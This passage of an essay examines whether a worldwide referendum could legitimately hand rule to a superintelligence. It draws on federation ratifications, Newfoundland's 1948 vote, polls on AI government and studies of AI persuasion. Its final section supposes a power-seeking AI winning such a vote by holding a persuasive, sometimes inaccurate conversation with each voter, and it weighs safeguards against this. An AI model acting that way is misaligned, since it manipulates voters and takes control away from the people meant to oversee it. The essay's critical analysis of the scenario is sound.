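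A worldwide referendum would seek a mandate from people directly. It would also seem to avoid what Mendez and Germann call the boundary problem, the question of who is entitled to decide, because it would leave out no people or territory. But it would not settle whether a majority could bind the rest. Locke required people to agree to majority rule before it could bind them, and Indians and Icelanders, for example, have never agreed to let each other outvote them.

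### How federations combined the consent of several peoples

Founders of federations faced a smaller version of this problem, and they treated those who refused in different ways.

| Federation | What it took to begin | Who refused | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1787–1790 | Approval by nine of thirteen states | North Carolina and Rhode Island, at first | They stayed outside until they ratified |
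| Switzerland, 1848 | No threshold set in advance | Six and a half of 22 cantons | The new constitution bound them anyway |
| Australia, 1898–1900 | A separate vote in each colony that joined | New South Wales, at first | It voted again on changed terms |

The thirteen American states already had a joint constitution, which they could amend only by unanimous agreement. The convention that wrote a new one in 1787 ignored that requirement and provided that the new constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that had done so. Twelve states decided through conventions of elected delegates.

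Rhode Island's legislature put the U.S. Constitution to a vote in town meetings instead of calling a convention. CSAC's *Rhode Island Chronology, 1772–1790* (2023) gives the result as 2,714 to 238 against, although many supporters of the Constitution stayed away. By the end of 1789 the legislature had refused thirteen times to call a convention, according to CSAC's *Rhode Island Democracy Rejects the Constitution* (2021).

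The new federal government started work in March 1789 without Rhode Island. That August, the state's main ports, Providence and Newport, petitioned Congress not to charge their ships the duties that foreign ships paid. According to EBSCO, a measure on imported goods put more pressure on the state from 15 January 1790. On 17 January, the governor broke a tie in the upper house to call a convention. The delegates met in March and adjourned without deciding. On 18 May the US Senate passed a bill that discriminated against Rhode Island's trade, and on 29 May the convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32.

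Voters had elected those delegates, so the reversal had some popular basis. But the state did not repeat the referendum, and the party that had opposed the constitution won the state election again that April. Charging Rhode Islanders the same duties as other foreigners was a fair consequence of staying out, but singling out their trade for worse treatment was a penalty. The same distinction separates de Gaulle's withdrawal of aid to Guinea from his officials' sabotage there.

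The Swiss did not let any canton stay out. In November 1847 the majority of cantons defeated a league of seven Catholic cantons in a short civil war, and then drafted a federal constitution. Fifteen and a half cantons accepted it and six and a half rejected it (some cantons count as halves), and the cantons' joint assembly declared it in force for all of them. Most of the defeated cantons voted No. In Lucerne, officials counted non-voters as Yes votes. Switzerland's stability since then is evidence that the constitution worked well, but not that the defeated cantons consented to it.

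Australia's colonies handled refusals best. In June 1898 New South Wales voted Yes by 71,595 to 66,228, but its parliament had required at least 80,000 Yes votes, so the proposal failed there. The colonial premiers then agreed to changes, including a national capital in New South Wales, and the colony accepted the new terms in 1899. New Zealand had joined the early discussions but never held a vote, and it remains a separate country. Most women and most Aboriginal people could not vote, so these were agreements between colonies more than between peoples.

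Locke gives a reason to prefer the Australian method. He thought any number of people could form a community without asking the others, because the others kept the freedom they already had. New Zealanders kept theirs when they stayed out of the Australian federation. A country that voted against AI rule would be in the same position only if the superintelligence left it alone and the countries under its rule kept trading with it.

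### Newfoundland's majority applied to the world

Newfoundlanders voted to join Canada in 1948 by 52.3 percent to 47.7, on a turnout of 85 percent. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, and its age groups imply that about 5.9 billion of them are adults. If all of those adults voted and split as Newfoundland did, about 2.8 billion people would lose the vote.

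| Yes share | People overruled if every adult votes | People overruled at 85% turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 52.3%, as in Newfoundland | 2.8 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Two thirds | 2.0 billion | 1.7 billion |

Two billion people could include every adult in India and Europe. Another 2.4 billion people, the world's children, would have no vote at all.

A stronger objection to a world vote than the number of people outvoted is that the losers could not leave, and under AI rule they might have no later election in which to try again. Newfoundlanders who could not accept the vote to join Canada could move abroad, and those who stayed could vote in Canadian elections. The number of losers does not by itself make a majority decision unfair. Their share would be the same as in Newfoundland, and nobody thinks democracy is less legitimate in India than in Iceland because an Indian election disappoints more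 people.

Unfree voting would also distort the total. Suppose a third of the voters lived under governments that could deliver a 95 percent Yes vote. The proposal would then win a worldwide majority if only 28 percent of the other voters supported it. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need 53 percent of them. That is a good argument for the higher threshold, but rigged votes could still make up almost half of the Yes total.

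Counting countries instead of people would create a different distortion. Under the American nine-of-thirteen rule, 134 members of the United Nations would have to agree, and the 134 least populous together have well under a fifth of the world's population. A world vote could require majorities of both people and countries, much as Switzerland and Australia require majorities of both voters and cantons or states to amend their constitutions. But people would have to agree on that rule before they voted.

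### What people say about AI government now

Pollsters have begun to ask about AI rule. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a telephone and online survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored it. Respondents were asked about a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Of the respondents, 41 percent supported the proposal, 49 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. Slightly over a third would let an AI determine individual rights, and about as many would let one control the world's largest militaries.

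The wording probably raised support. The question first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, and it asked them to assume that AI would continue to improve. Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre that worked on the poll, blames the support on young people's disillusionment with institutions. But in the breakdown from Rasmussen Reports, support was 57 percent among respondents who strongly approved of President Trump and 24 percent among those who strongly disapproved, so unhappiness with the current government cannot be the whole explanation.

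Britons were much more hostile in an academic survey from November 2024. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan how far they supported "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Nearly four in five British respondents chose the lowest of five answers, "Do not support at all". On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 1.4 in Britain and 2.2 in Japan. Support was higher for AI that only helped members of parliament decide, at 2.1 in Britain and 2.5 in Japan. This survey covered adults of all ages and did not remind them of their complaints about politicians, though the word "robots" may have put some people off.

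The best-known demand for public consent concerns building superintelligence, which would come before any question of letting it rule. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

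The public-support condition is valuable because it would still apply if scientists declared the technology safe. But the statement leaves open which public must agree, how large a majority counts as strong, and who decides whether the condition has been met. Newfoundland waited years for self-government partly because nobody had defined "self-supporting", the condition it had to meet.

The Institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that it ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to Hardin, 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a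 race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because a person can want more regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not asked humanity for its approval but that the Institute had, although the poll covered only US adults.

Even a perfect sample of the world could not consent for everyone else. The 1,496 young Americans had no mandate from other voters, and nobody told them that their answers would change who governed. They had no terms to read and heard no campaign against the idea. A person can reasonably tell a pollster that an idea sounds appealing and then vote against it after seeing the details. Surveys are more useful as a check on official results. Where four in five people reject AI government outright, a sudden official Yes of 90 percent should raise suspicion.

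### A candidate that could talk to every voter

An AI seeking power could also change opinion quickly without fraud, by holding a separate conversation with each voter. Existing systems are very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain rate a policy proposal, discuss it by text with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes, and rate it again.

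| Persuader | Shift in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 points |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it could supply more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached human debaters.

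A more persuasive AI can also be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. It estimates that an AI set up for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but that almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, people were largely unable to tell when an AI was giving them false information.

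*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports how people said they would vote after talking to an AI that supported one of two candidates, which is a more direct measure of voting than a shift on an opinion scale. Their answers differed by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States and about 6 to 10 in Canada and Poland, depending on which candidate the AI supported. In Newfoundland, the result would have been reversed if 2.4 percent of voters had changed sides. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cautions that people in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore an AI altogether. That is a good reason to expect smaller effects from a chatbot that people have to seek out, but a weaker reason to expect them from an AI that already handles people's medical appointments and tax returns.

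Trying to persuade voters is legitimate, and a superintelligence with a strong case should be free to make it. But voters would depend on the superintelligence for much of their information about it. Warnings about bias help only a little. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it argued with them about economics. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent.

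The campaign would be fairer if the No side had an equally capable AI, but one would have to exist and its makers would have to let it argue that side. Officials could also limit the AI candidate to short, slow messages, but it would still argue its case in every home with the skill of a champion debater.

A second vote, held a year after the first and before any transfer of power, may be a better safeguard because it would show whether support had lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A majority won by persuasion could therefore disappear within a year, while the ruler it had chosen stayed in office. The AI would have to stop campaigning between the votes, because nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.
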